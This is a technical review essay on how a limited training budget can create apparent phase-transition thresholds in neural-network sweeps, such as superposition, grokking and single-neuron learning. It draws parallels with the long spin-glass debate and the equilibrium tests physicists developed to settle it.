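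Longer training probably wouldn't change the main pattern. In these networks the dedicated fraction falls from 1.00 at s = 0 to 0.00 by s = 0.8, so the transition lies where features are common, and the 20-feature networks gave the right answer at those sparsities. Beyond s = 0.8 theory predicts superposition, so undertraining would not change the classification. It could still affect how features share dimensions, for example by leaving them disordered when a longer run would arrange them into pairs or polygons.

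A control cell only shows that the budget was enough for the control's task, which here is the easiest on the grid. When there are more features than dimensions, the network can settle into different arrangements of the features, and Elhage and colleagues found that gradient descent has trouble moving between them. For five features in two dimensions, they had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss. Some of the rejected runs may have been stuck, in which case training them longer would not have helped.

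In the larger networks, which have 20 dimensions for 160 features, at most about 20 features can have a dimension to themselves, yet Bal reports a dedicated fraction of 1.00 at s = 0. The cause appears to be the formula for D_i, which Bal prints with W_i where Elhage and colleagues have the unit vector Ŵ_i. Bal points out with an example that this version can give a score of 1 to a feature the network has almost dropped, so the features counted as "dedicated" in these cells include some that the network barely stores.

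Multiplying Bal's D_i by ‖W_i‖² gives the original measure, which changes another finding. With 160 features at s = 0.99, Bal reports D_i of about 0.08, below the cut-off for superposition, and proposes a third regime called "diffuse sharing". But ‖W_i‖² is about 1.40 there, so the original measure gives about 0.11, which counts as ordinary superposition. (If 160 features shared 20 dimensions equally, each would have 0.125.) Longer training would not correct either figure, because the problem is in the measurement.

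### Checking the loss and checking the geometry

Other studies trained the same model for much longer. One of them, *Emergent phases of superposition*, varied the number of dimensions with up to 65,536 features. Small networks leave out some features, even when all are equally common and important, while large ones store every feature. The theory puts the change at a width of roughly E log(n/E), where n is the number of features and E is the average number active per example. For 10,000 features with 50 active, the width is about 265.

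At these settings each feature is active in only 0.5% of examples, which is sparser than anything in Bal's grid. But each training step used 10,000 fresh examples, so the average feature was active about 50 times per step and 1.5 million times in 30,000 steps. Nearly every step therefore provided a signal about every feature. The study also measured how many features the networks stored, and its results held in the longer runs.

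Extending the runs to 50,000 steps may have been a weaker test of convergence than it appears. The learning rate fell to 5% of its peak by step 20,000 and stayed there. If the longer runs kept this schedule, the extra 20,000 steps added only about 9% to the sum of the learning rates. The large number of examples per step is probably better evidence that the networks had converged.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained networks with 10,240 features for 20,000 steps of 2,048 examples each. Separate tests with up to 80,000 steps and up to 8,192 examples per step did not change the final loss. This is the right check because their main claim is about how the loss falls as the network gets wider.

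The loss curve is weaker evidence of how the networks arrange rare features. In one of the datasets, the probability that a feature is active is proportional to its rank to the power −1.2, and each example has one active feature on average. The rarest feature appears in about 130 of the 41 million examples in a 20,000-step run. It contributes so little to the loss that its direction could be far from settled without visibly affecting the curve.

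In sparse autoencoders, which interpretability researchers train to separate superposed features, the loss can also settle long before the geometry does. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a case where the reconstruction loss levelled off by epoch 20, while a measure of how well the learned directions match between runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. In tests on a language model with 410 million weights, the stability of the results seemed to depend on whether the autoencoder's size, relative to the effective number of dimensions in the data, crossed a threshold. With enough training, all the sizes tested reached similar agreement between runs, 4.3 to 4.7 times the level expected by chance, and the threshold disappeared.

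### Transitions in the posterior and in training

The toy model also has Bayesian transitions, as *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* shows. They happen in the posterior, the distribution over weights given N training examples. Each arrangement of the weights has a score, approximately

F = N L + λ log N + c,

where L is its loss, λ measures its complexity and c is treated as a constant. The arrangement with the lowest F has most of the probability.

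The main experiment had six features in two dimensions, with exactly one feature active in each example. Two of the arrangements are a regular pentagon, which leaves out one feature, and a regular hexagon, which stores all six. The hexagon has the lower loss, 0.048 against 0.069, but it also fixes three more numbers, the two coordinates of the sixth feature and its bias. Each adds one half to λ, raising it from 7 to 8.5. The simpler pentagon has the higher posterior probability when there are few examples, and the hexagon overtakes it as the number of examples, N, grows. The formula predicts the switch near N = 600, and random samples from the posterior showed it between 600 and 700.

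Gradient training did not reproduce this switch. With 1,000 examples, enough for the posterior to favour the hexagon, runs of 225,000 steps passed through long plateaus and sudden drops in loss. Networks were seen to move from one four-sided arrangement to another, or to the pentagon, but never from the pentagon to the hexagon. The paper notes that this move may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. A sweep over N using trained networks could therefore miss a threshold that exists in the posterior. Bal's first sweep had the opposite problem, showing a spurious threshold.

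The paper also proposes that every transition during training has a Bayesian counterpart between the same two arrangements, though not the other way round. Its analysis supports this for most of the observed transitions and is inconclusive for two, both between four-sided arrangements.

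## Critical slowing down near a true transition

In Bal's first sweep, slow training produced an apparent threshold where none existed. Training also slows down near a true critical point, because of the transition itself. Unconverged runs are therefore not evidence against a transition, but a fixed training budget makes even a real threshold appear in the wrong place.

### Relaxation near a critical point

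Critical slowing down is the growth of the relaxation time without bound as a system approaches a true critical point. The growth usually follows a power law,

τ ∝ |g − g_c|^(−a),

where g is the control parameter, g_c its critical value and a a positive exponent.

In a magnet, the slowness comes from patches of aligned spins. The patches widen as the temperature approaches its critical value, and their typical width ξ grows as |g − g_c|^(−ν). A simulation that changes one spin at a time takes longer to flip a wide patch than a narrow one. If that time grows as ξ^z, where z is the dynamical critical exponent, then a = νz.

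Patches in a finite magnet can't be wider than the magnet, so its relaxation time at the critical point is finite and grows as L^z, where L is the length of a side. For the magnet-like system that Del Bono and colleagues study, z is 2 under standard simulation rules, so doubling L quadruples the relaxation time. Under rules that keep the total magnetisation fixed, z is 4. The critical point is the same in both cases because it depends only on the probabilities of the arrangements, whereas z also depends on how the system moves between them. Similarly, changing the optimiser can change how fast a network's training time grows near a transition without moving the transition.

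### A minimum that flattens

The simplest case has one weight x and the loss ½kx², where k is the curvature at the minimum. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηk, so after t steps

x_t = x_0(1 − ηk)^t ≈ x_0 e^(−ηkt).

The relaxation time is 1/(ηk). With η = 0.1, it is 10 steps for k = 1 and 10,000 steps for k = 0.001. If the curvature k shrinks in proportion to |g − g_c|, the relaxation time grows as 1/|g − g_c|, which is the power law with a = 1. This slowdown is hard to see in the loss, because with k = 0.001 a weight one unit from the minimum adds only 0.0005 to the loss.

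At the critical point itself k is zero, and the next term in the loss takes over. If that term is ¼bx⁴, the weight follows dx/dt = −ηbx³, which gives

x_t = x_0 / √(1 + 2ηb x_0² t).

The weight now shrinks as t^(−1/2). With x_0 = 1 and ηb = 0.01, it reaches 0.1 after about 5,000 steps and 0.01 after about 500,000. At an ordinary minimum with ηk = 0.01, it reaches the same values after about 230 and 460 steps. *Robust Near-Critical Dynamics in Heavy-Tailed Neural Networks* (2026) derives an equation with the same cubic term for the large-scale behaviour of a class of networks, and derives the same t^(−1/2) decay at their critical point.

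With a single weight, a higher learning rate could make up for a small curvature. A real network has many directions with different curvatures, and the steepest one limits the learning rate. If the learning rate is above 2/k_max, each step in that direction overshoots by more than the last. The number of steps needed to converge therefore depends on the ratio k_max/k_min, and training slows down when the flattest direction gets flatter or the steepest gets steeper.

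### Training on data from a critical system

Del Bono and colleagues found slowing of the second kind. A diffusion model generates data by starting from noise and removing it step by step. For their one-layer linear network, learning to remove noise splits into a separate problem for each wavelength in the data. Each problem has a quadratic loss, whose curvature at low noise levels is the data's variance at that wavelength.

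At the critical point, the longest waves in a system of side L have a variance proportional to L². The loss curves so sharply along these waves that the learning rate must fall as 1/L². The curvature along the short waves is unchanged, so at the lower learning rate they take a time proportional to L² to learn.

A constant budget therefore produces worse models as the system grows. Del Bono and colleagues' formula for a one-dimensional system, which closely matched their simulations, gives the following values. The parameter m measures the distance from the critical point (m = 0).

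| Side L | Relaxation time at m = 0 | Error after 500 epochs at m = 0 | Relaxation time at m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 211 epochs | 9% | 19 epochs |
| 40 | 842 epochs | 55% | 21 epochs |
| 80 | 3,368 epochs | 86% | 21 epochs |

At m = 1 the error after 500 epochs is negligible for all three sizes.

The same formula predicts the result of a sweep over m. Suppose the system is very large and a network succeeds if its error is below 10%. The apparent threshold is then at m = 0.31 with 500 epochs and at m = 0.10 with 5,000. The network can learn the data at every m above zero, so both thresholds result from the limit on training epochs.

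The exponent depends on the training method. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, reduces the growth in training time from L² to L. Going from L = 20 to L = 80 then multiplies the training time by 4 instead of 16. Two more elaborate optimisers, Adam and the related Adagrad, failed to reach the exact solution. A second linear layer reduces the growth to log L, but in a simplified calculation where all layers start out equal, three layers give L^(2/3) and very deep networks return to L².

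### A classifier with a known boundary

For one small model, the long-run result is known on both sides of the threshold. In *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2025) analysed logistic regression, a standard way to sort examples into two classes with a weighted sum of their coordinates. In their task, one coordinate gives the label away: it is +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The other d coordinates are random noise with standard deviation σ. The control parameter is λ = d/N, where N is the number of training examples. (This λ has nothing to do with weight decay, and the model uses none.)

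Flipping the sign of every example in one class turns the task into giving a positive score to every example. The score is

f(x) = b + S·x,

where x holds the noise coordinates, S their weights and b the weight of the useful coordinate. The accuracy on new examples is Φ(b/(σ‖S‖)), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below u. Perfect generalisation requires b to outgrow the length of S without limit.

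Whether it does so depends on whether the training set is "separable from the origin", meaning that some plane through the origin has all the flipped training points on one side, so the noise alone is enough to classify them. If it is separable, S grows without bound in the separating direction. Both b and S grow as the logarithm of time, their ratio converges, and the accuracy tends to Φ(1/(σM)), where M is the distance from the best such plane to the nearest point. If no such plane exists, a large S in any direction would badly misclassify some training example. S therefore converges to a finite value S_∞ while b keeps growing, and the accuracy tends to 100%.

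Wendel proved in 1962 that the probability that a random training set is separable equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. About half the tosses come up heads, so large training sets are almost never separable below λ = 1/2 and almost always separable above it. At λ = 0.48, about 21% of training sets with N = 400 are separable, but practically none with N = 40,000. This is a phase transition in the physicist's sense, because the change becomes singular as N and d grow together. A training budget can't cause this sharpening, since the theorem is about the data alone.

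### The delay just below one half

When the data are almost separable, S_∞ is very long. If the noise coordinates are also strong (large σ), S moves towards S_∞ much faster than b grows, because the noise weights are sped up by a factor of σ². The classifier therefore first fits its training set through the noise. It generalises only when b has caught up, and this delay produces grokking because b grows only as the logarithm of time.

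Beck and colleagues reduced the problem to two points on a line to find how long this takes. Close to λ = 1/2, and with σ so large that S reaches its final value at once, the length of S measured in units of 1/σ is log(1/(1 − 2λ)), while b is about log(ηt/2). Reaching 95% accuracy requires b to be 1.645 times that length. Combining the formulas gives

t ≈ (2/η)(1 − 2λ)^(−1.645).

If success is defined by accuracy, the delay follows a power law, with an exponent of 1.28 for 90% accuracy and 2.33 for 99%. If success means reaching a very low loss, the delay grows faster than any power. The test loss then reaches the target later than the training loss by a factor of 2 exp(½ log²(1 − 2λ)), which is about 28 at λ = 0.45 and about 80,000 at λ = 0.495.

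A sweep with a fixed budget would put the boundary too low, because the slow runs are all on the generalising side. With η = 0.01 and a 95% criterion, the formula puts the apparent threshold at these values:

| Training budget | Apparent threshold in λ |
|---|---|
| 10,000 steps | 0.454 |
| 100,000 steps | 0.489 |
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.497 |

At λ = 0.47, an experimenter with a budget of 10,000 steps would report that the classifier memorises, although it would eventually generalise perfectly.

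Beck and colleagues found that the time to a given accuracy becomes infinite only if both λ approaches 1/2 and σ grows without limit. At λ = 1/2, b grows as log t and S only as log log t, so the classifier reaches 95% accuracy in a finite time for any fixed σ. Just above 1/2, M is so small that the long-run accuracy is still close to 100%. With moderate noise and unlimited training, a 95% criterion would therefore put the boundary slightly above 1/2.

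Their main simulations used N = 40,000 and σ = 5, and showed a large delay only when λ was just below 1/2. They plotted grokking time against λ by averaging over 100 random training sets of N = 400. At that size, about a fifth of the sets at λ = 0.48 are separable, so the measurements near 1/2 mix slow runs with runs that would never generalise fully.

### Whether all grokking has this cause

Beck and colleagues conjecture that grokking in other settings also comes from a nearby critical point, but say they can't show this rigorously. They compare λ to the fraction of the table used for training in Power and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where the delay is longest near the smallest fraction that works. Test accuracy in their classifier rises from the start, whereas in the arithmetic experiments it first stays at chance level. They regard this difference as superficial, and they reproduced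 the flat stretch with Adam, N = 4,000 and λ = 0.495. But a linear classifier has no features to discover, and the clean split between perfect and imperfect generalisation requires a useful coordinate with almost no noise. When they added more noise to that coordinate, the delay remained but the final accuracy fell below 100%.

A similar model shows that a long delay doesn't require a nearby critical point. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) gave each example a useful coordinate of size ε and d noise coordinates of size about 1. The network multiplies the useful coordinate by two trainable weights, u and v, and trains on squared error. The noise weights fit the training labels quickly, while the product uv grows on the time scale

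ℓ = 1/(2ε(1 − d/n)),

where n is the number of examples. The wait for 95% test accuracy is several times ℓ. The formula has two ways to produce a long wait. With n = 400, a network with d = 360 and ε = 0.01 has ℓ = 500. So does one with d = 200 and ε = 0.002, although it is far from the interpolation edge at d = n. Its delay comes from the weak signal.

Gning and Dohmatob found that a flattening minimum causes a second delay near the edge. The smallest curvature in the noise directions tends to zero, and noise weights keep test accuracy down even after the network has learned the useful coordinate. For a weak enough signal, the extra wait is ½ℓ log(1/(1 − d/n)), or about 2.2ℓ at n = 400 and d = 395. The conjecture may well hold for delays of this kind, but we can't tell from a grokking curve alone which delay produced it.

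They also prove that the wait grows without limit as the sample size n increases, if ε shrinks relative to 1 − d/n. With ε and d/n fixed, ℓ doesn't depend on n, so the theorem doesn't mean that more data slows training.

Weight decay gives their model a threshold that longer training can't remove. With d = 360, n = 400 and ε = 0.01, the formulas imply that a decay above about 0.00017 keeps test accuracy below 95% forever. In their experiments, a decay of 0.001 did prevent the network from reaching the target. Just below the threshold, the network takes longer to reach the target, but this time grows only logarithmically as the decay approaches the threshold. For a network that starts with 1% of the useful coordinate's full contribution, the formula gives about 3,100 time units with no decay and 6,400 with a decay 1% below the threshold. A training budget of 10,000 units would therefore locate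 the threshold almost exactly. In general, the error from using a finite budget to locate a real threshold depends on how steeply the relaxation time rises near it.

### Finding a hidden direction

A rate also vanishes at the threshold of about δ = 6.0 examples per dimension that Montanari and Wang predicted for a single neuron. In its first few steps, the neuron fits its training examples a little without learning the hidden direction, and arrives near a saddle, a point where the loss surface curves up in some directions and down in others. Above the threshold, one of the downward directions points partly along the hidden one. The neuron's overlap with the hidden direction starts at only about 1/√d in d dimensions, then grows exponentially. At the threshold, the loss no longer curves down more steeply along that downward direction than along the others, which is why learning slows down nearby.

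In runs with d = 5,000, the neuron learned nothing at δ = 5. At δ = 10 it found the direction after about 300 steps, and at δ = 15 after about 100. A sweep that stopped each run at 200 steps would have recorded a failure at 10 and a success at 15, and placed the threshold at about twice its true value. In both this case and the linear classifier, stopping early makes some settings that would eventually succeed appear to fail. In the linear classifier these slow runs are below the threshold, so the estimated threshold is too low instead of too high.

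Finite dimension has the opposite effect. Montanari and Wang calculated the δ needed for a useful downward direction to exist after t steps. It starts at 4.35, reaches 5.85 after ten steps, and approaches about 6.05 in an extrapolation to infinite time. Their prediction takes the dimension to infinity first, then the time. In that limit the neuron stays near the saddle for a time proportional to log d, which is long enough that only the final value matters. But log d is only about 8.5 when d is 5,000. They note that at moderate dimensions a neuron may escape early, while the required δ is still below its final value, and so learn at δ below 6.0.

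The success rates that matched the prediction came from runs of at most 1,000 steps. Montanari and Wang also stopped a run if its overlap with the hidden direction changed by less than 0.01 over 500 steps, and a neuron still near the saddle could meet that condition. The stopping rule could raise the measured threshold and the finite dimension could lower it, so the close match to 6.0 might be partly due to these errors cancelling. Repeating the sweep with longer runs at each dimension would separate the two effects.

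The threshold also depends on both the network and the data. With a different activation function, the formula a neuron uses to turn its input into an output, the predicted threshold fell to 3.6. A method designed for this task can find the direction with as few as 0.5 examples per dimension.

### Extrapolating to an infinite learning time

When no theory gives the critical value, an experimenter can try to locate it from the successful runs alone. Hertz and Tyrcha (2025) did this in *Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks*, using networks that learned to predict the next chord in Bach chorales. A recurrent network feeds its internal state back into itself, so it can use earlier chords. The control parameter was the width w, the number of units in each layer, and the training set had 4,597 chord changes.

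Hertz and Tyrcha measured how long each network took to bring its training loss down to a target, counting time as the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Narrower networks took far longer. If the time grows as 1/(w − w_c), as it does for a flattening quadratic minimum, its reciprocal falls linearly to zero as the width w decreases to the critical width w_c. The measured reciprocals fell almost linearly, and they fitted a quadratic curve to allow for a slight bend. For a loss target of 0.01, the fitted curves reached zero at widths of about 110, 64 and 36 for networks with one, two and five hidden layers.

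This method uses only runs that finished, so it doesn't assume that runs that hit the budget would never succeed. It does assume that the curve continues to zero beyond the last measured point. Suppose the reciprocal were instead proportional to log(1 + e^((w − 64)/5)). Above w = 75, this curve is within 5% of a straight line that reaches zero at w = 64, but it never reaches zero itself. A network of width 50 would still succeed, but it would take about 88 times as long as one of width 90.

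Hertz and Tyrcha say that their conclusion depends on the extrapolation. To estimate the width at which a network could learn the data perfectly, they also extrapolate the critical widths for several loss targets to a target of zero. They say that the data for five layers don't show whether a straight line suits this second extrapolation.

Other evidence makes a real limit more plausible. After very long training, the loss of a two-layer network of width 30 appeared to level off at about 0.13, well above the targets near 0.01. That figure also comes from a fitted curve, but a second run from different starting weights decayed at about the same rate. The near-straight lines appeared again with a different set of chorales, and with another loss function when the network was trained on all the data at every step.

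Most of the points come from single runs, although the smoothness of the curves suggests that chance variation was small. The two sets of chorales were similar in size, so the experiment can't show whether the change at w_c sharpens as the task and the network grow together. A more direct test of the extrapolation would need runs closer to w_c, which take the longest to finish. Hertz and Tyrcha also had to use smaller learning rates near w_c, which slowed the computation further.

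## The spin-glass precedent and the tests for equilibrium

Physicists spent more than twenty years arguing over a threshold of this kind in spin glasses, which are magnets with random, conflicting couplings. Simulations showed spin glasses freezing suddenly as they cooled, either because of a phase transition or because the simulations had stopped too early. The answer turned out to differ between two dimensions and three.

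### Magnets with conflicting couplings

In a spin glass, some neighbouring spins favour pointing the same way and others favour pointing in opposite directions. Rieger (1995), in *Monte Carlo Studies of Ising Spin Glasses and Random Field Systems*, describes the standard model, which Edwards and Anderson introduced. With no outside field, its energy is

H = −Σ J_ij S_i S_j,

where each spin S_i is +1 or −1 and the sum runs over neighbouring pairs. The couplings J_ij are random numbers that never change during a simulation, often +1 or −1 with equal probability. Four spins in a square with three positive couplings and one negative can't satisfy all four at once. Physicists call this conflict frustration. It gives a large lattice a great many arrangements with low energy, separated by arrangements with higher energy.

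The frozen spins in a spin glass don't share a common direction, so the magnetisation can't serve as the order parameter. One substitute, q, is calculated by averaging each spin over the observation time, squaring the result, and averaging the squares over all spins. It is 1 if no spin ever flips, and tends to 0 if every spin points up and down equally often.

Early simulations in two dimensions showed two signs of a transition. The susceptibility, which measures how strongly the magnetisation responds to a small field, had a cusp at an apparently well-defined freezing temperature. Below that temperature, q was clearly above zero.

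But q depends on how long the simulation runs. Suppose the correlation between a spin's directions at two times fades as e^(−t/τ), where t is the time between them. Over an observation time t,

q = (2τ/t)[1 − (τ/t)(1 − e^(−t/τ))].

The long-run value of q is zero, but q is 0.97 when the observation time t is a tenth of τ, 0.74 when t equals τ, and 0.18 when t is ten times τ. If τ rises steeply as the magnet cools, q rises from almost 0 to almost 1 near the temperature where τ equals t. A fixed training budget produces the same kind of apparent threshold, but here the control parameter is temperature.

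As with glass, the threshold can look stable even when the run is made longer. If τ grows as e^(B/T), where T is the temperature and B is a constant, doubling a run of 10,000 steps lowers the apparent freezing temperature by only 7%.

A comparison published in 1979 showed the same freezing in two, three, four and five dimensions. Even in five dimensions, the order parameter seemed to decay with the logarithm of time over several powers of ten. This suggested that there was either a transition in all of these dimensions, which seemed more likely, or in none. Both possibilities were wrong, because the three-dimensional model has a transition above absolute zero and the two-dimensional model does not, although the cusp appeared in both.

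### Exact answers for the same lattices

In 1979 and 1980, Ingo Morgenstern and Kurt Binder compared spin-glass simulations with exact results. A 16 × 16 lattice has 2^256 arrangements of spins, too many to list, but a recursive calculation can add spins a few at a time and keep one running sum for each arrangement of the latest row. A row of 16 spins requires 65,536 sums. The method works only for narrow lattices.

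They then ran Monte Carlo simulations on the same lattices, with the same random couplings. A Monte Carlo simulation proposes random changes and accepts them with probabilities that lead, in the long run, to the equilibrium distribution. Any difference from the exact result, apart from statistical error, therefore had to come from not running the simulation for long enough.

In the exact results, correlations between spins died away quickly with distance, even well below the apparent freezing temperature. In a frozen phase, distant spins would have kept a fixed relation to one another. Morgenstern and Binder concluded that the freezing was a nonequilibrium effect. They also suggested that a transition happens only at absolute zero, because correlations reached further as the temperature fell.

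The time the simulations needed to reach equilibrium grew so steeply with lattice size that equilibrium was probably irrelevant to experiments on real magnets of this kind. A laboratory sample would stay frozen throughout any experiment. A threshold that depends on the training budget can likewise matter in practice if no feasible run is long enough to move it.

Fernández disagreed in 1982, taking a peak that grew with lattice size in finite-lattice calculations as a sign of a transition above zero temperature. The reply in 1983 was that the exact calculations gave a finite correlation length throughout that temperature range, whereas a continuous transition requires an infinite one.

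Small lattices couldn't fully settle the question, and later data could also be fitted with a non-zero freezing temperature. It was still debated in 2001, when Houdayer, in *A Cluster Monte Carlo Algorithm for 2-Dimensional Spin Glasses*, reached equilibrium on lattices of up to 100 × 100 spins. Curves for different sizes crossed, but the crossing moved to lower temperatures as the lattices grew. A scaling form with a non-zero freezing temperature fitted the data less well than one with a transition at zero, despite having two more adjustable parameters. In the zero-temperature form, the correlation length grows as e^(2/T), so cooling from T = 0.5 to T = 0.25 multiplies it by about 55.

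Wu, Sandvik and Kao (2026), in *Annealing Dynamics of the Two-Dimensional Fully Frustrated Ising Model*, list two-dimensional spin glasses among the systems with a transition exactly at zero temperature. Morgenstern and Binder were right about that, but they were probably wrong that spin glasses with couplings of ±1 have no lasting order even at absolute zero. Wu and colleagues report that recent studies have converged on a non-zero order parameter there.

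### The opposite outcome in three dimensions

The transition in three dimensions is real, and a physicist who applied the lesson from two dimensions would have rejected it. Morgenstern and Ogielski were among the first to find good evidence for it, in 1985, using a computer built for the purpose. Work from that period put the critical temperature at about 1.2, in units of the coupling strength.

The three-dimensional model also relaxes very slowly. Rieger quotes a dynamical critical exponent z of about 6.1, compared with about 2 for the simple magnet. Doubling the side of the lattice at the critical temperature therefore multiplies the relaxation time by nearly 70. In 1994, another group found that its data fitted a transition at a non-zero temperature, but fitted one at zero temperature slightly better.

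Kawashima and Young (1995), in *Phase Transition in the Three-Dimensional ±J Ising Spin Glass*, wrote that "the consensus of opinion has changed several times". They saw three possibilities: a transition to a frozen phase, a transition with no lasting order below it, and no transition above zero temperature. They simulated lattices with sides of up to 24 spins, averaged over thousands of random sets of couplings, and used about nine years of processor time. Below a temperature of about 1.1, larger lattices gave values that indicated more order, as a frozen phase requires. They estimated the critical temperature at 1.11 ± 0.04. The effect was small, and they did not rule out the other two possibilities.

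Larger simulations confirmed the transition. In *Critical Behavior of the Three-Dimensional Ising Spin Glass*, Ballesteros, Cruz and colleagues measured the correlation length directly and ruled out the kind of transition, known from some two-dimensional magnets, that produces no lasting order. In *Critical parameters of the three-dimensional Ising spin glass*, Baity-Jesi, Baños and colleagues (2013) simulated lattices with sides of up to 40 sites and obtained a transition temperature of 1.102 ± 0.003. They remark that it took 25 years to show that the model has a continuous transition, although experiments on real spin glasses had found evidence of one several years earlier.

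Estimates of the transition temperature moved little while opinion changed. *Universality in three-dimensional Ising spin glasses*, by Katzgraber, Körner and Young, collects two decades of estimates, and those for the standard model with ±1 couplings all lie between 1.11 and 1.20. The paper's own value, 1.120 ± 0.004, differs from the later estimate of 1.102 by several times the stated errors. Both teams checked for equilibrium, so the difference probably arises because Katzgraber and colleagues left the correction for finite lattice size out of their fits.

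### Doubling the observation time

The simplest test for equilibrium is to measure every quantity of interest after t steps, then after 2t, 4t and so on. Katzgraber and colleagues required the last three results to agree within their error bars.

One long run can provide all the measurements. In *On the Use of Optimized Monte Carlo Methods for Studying Spin Glasses* (2000), Marinari, Parisi and colleagues averaged over the last half of the run, then over the quarter before it, then over the eighth before that, which keeps the early, unsettled part of the run out of the averages over later windows. At about half the critical temperature, their main measurement was stable over the last eight windows, from about 10,000 steps to two million.

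If the results keep changing by more than their errors, the run had not reached equilibrium. If they agree, there was no large change over the times tested, but the test can still miss a slow drift. For example, if q falls by 0.1 for every tenfold increase in time, it falls by only 0.03 per doubling, and three results with errors of ±0.03 would appear to agree. A system can also pass the test while stuck in a metastable state, which lasts a long time but is not the long-run state.

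After a spin glass is cooled, its response to a change in the magnetic field depends on how long it has been cold. Physicists call this ageing. An infinite spin glass below a true transition ages forever, but in two dimensions ageing stops once the waiting time exceeds the equilibration time. Rieger points out that neither experiments nor simulations can distinguish the two cases when the equilibration time is astronomically long.

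The simulation length needed also varies between systems with the same settings. For their largest lattices, Baity-Jesi and colleagues estimated a relaxation time for each set of couplings and ran the simulation for at least 16 times as long. For lattices with a side of 40, the shortest runs had 6.4 million steps and the longest 204.8 million, yet the average was only 1.4 times the minimum. Giving every run the average length would have used the same total computing time and stopped the slowest ones too early. In a training sweep, extending only the slow runs could likewise take little extra computing time, provided the others have really settled.

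### Starting from both sides

In a second test, researchers start one simulation from a random arrangement and another from an ordered one, then run both until their measurements agree. Houdayer used random arrangements and ground states, which are the arrangements with the lowest energy. The energy starts too high from a random arrangement and too low from a ground state, so the equilibrium value usually lies between the two curves until they meet.

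An ordered start can be hard to find, because the ground state of a spin glass is not obvious from its couplings. Houdayer needed a separate algorithm to find it. For the main simulations, Houdayer cooled each system until every copy at the lowest temperature was in a ground state, and then started the copies at all temperatures from those states. Warming a spin glass is easier than cooling it, because low-energy arrangements are rare.

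Kawashima and Young made the same two-sided check without using a ground state. They measured the overlap between two independent copies, which starts near zero and rises, and the overlap of one copy with itself at a later time, which starts high and falls. In one case they continued for ten times as long as the two values took to agree, and saw no further change.

When the two measurements continue to differ, at least one simulation still depends on its starting point. The difference gives a rough limit on the remaining error, which the doubling test can't provide. Agreement is good evidence of equilibrium, but both simulations could have reached the same metastable state, or their energies could match while some other quantity is still changing. Researchers can adapt the procedure to neural networks by starting from weights that already generalise.

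### Comparing with exact small cases

A third test, used by Morgenstern and Binder, is to solve a small system exactly, simulate the same system and compare the results. A mismatch beyond statistical error means that the simulation is too short or contains a mistake. Bal's cell with 20 features and 20 dimensions served as the same kind of check in the superposition sweep.

A match on a small system is weaker evidence about a large one, because relaxation times grow with size. Marinari and colleagues tested multicanonical sampling on a few three-dimensional spin glasses, with the same number of steps per cycle at each size. The method is designed to visit all energies equally often so that the system doesn't get trapped. All the samples with a side of 4 reached equilibrium, but only about 40% of those with a side of 6 did, and none with a side of 8, so testing only at side 4 would have missed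 the failures at larger sizes.

Checking several small sizes is therefore useful, because it shows how the time to reach the exact answer grows with size. Morgenstern and Binder did this by measuring equilibration times as well as final values.

### Using a faster algorithm

Two Monte Carlo algorithms can move through the arrangements in completely different ways and still have the same equilibrium. A sufficient condition, called detailed balance, is

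P(c) Π(c→c′) = P(c′) Π(c′→c),

where P(c) is the equilibrium probability of arrangement c and Π(c→c′) the probability of moving from c to c′. If the moves satisfy this equation and can eventually reach every arrangement, the simulation converges to P.

Houdayer's cluster move uses two copies of a spin glass with the same couplings:

1. Mark every site where the two copies disagree.
2. Pick a marked site at random, and find the connected group of marked sites around it.
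3. Flip the whole group in both copies.

Because the copies disagree on every site in the group, flipping the group in both copies swaps it between them. This leaves their total energy unchanged, so the move can carry a large group of spins across an energy barrier in one step. Because the move can't change the total energy by itself, Houdayer combined it with ordinary single-spin moves and with exchanges between copies at different temperatures. On a 50 × 50 lattice at a temperature of about 0.29, adding cluster moves made equilibration at least 1,000 times faster.

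In three dimensions the move is almost useless, because the sites where the two copies disagree form one giant group, and so do the sites where they agree. Exchanging a giant group amounts to swapping the copies' labels.

*Zero-temperature glass transition in two dimensions* (Berthier, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to liquids made of particles of many sizes. In an ordinary simulation, crowded particles trap one another. A swap move exchanges the diameters of two randomly chosen particles, which can free a trapped particle. At the temperature of the experimental glass transition, swaps made the simulation about 10¹⁰ times faster. At the lowest temperature, Berthier and colleagues estimate a speedup of 10⁴² times, which depends on extrapolating the speed of the ordinary simulation.

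With swaps, the liquid reached equilibrium at less than a third of its apparent glass temperature. Measurements of its entropy pointed to a true glass transition at absolute zero, with fitted transition temperatures within 0.003 of zero in the model's units. The lowest simulated temperature was 0.026, so the result depends on a fairly short extrapolation. Berthier and colleagues add that the evidence in three dimensions favours a transition above zero, as in spin glasses.

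If a threshold moves or disappears under the faster algorithm, at least one of the two simulations had not reached equilibrium. If both give the same threshold, slow dynamics is a less likely explanation, though the same obstacle might slow both algorithms. An algorithm designed to be faster may not be. Hatano and Gubernatis used multicanonical sampling to study three-dimensional spin glasses at low temperature, and their results supported a simple picture of the frozen phase. Marinari and colleagues simulated the same model by exchanging copies between temperatures and applied several equilibrium tests. Their values agreed with the earlier ones at high temperature but differed clearly at low temperature, where the multicanonical simulation had got stuck.

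### Where training differs from a magnet

A finite Monte Carlo simulation is guaranteed to have a single equilibrium that does not depend on the starting point or the choice of valid moves. Gradient descent has no such guarantee, so each test is harder to interpret when applied to training.

The weights may never settle. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) shows that the loss can keep falling in the long run even when the steps are too large for the weights to settle at a minimum. In some networks with weight decay, the loss has no stationary point. According to *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (2022), quantities that depend only on the function the network computes can still settle into a stable distribution. The doubling test therefore makes more sense for accuracy averaged over a window of steps than for individual weights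 or the accuracy at the last step.

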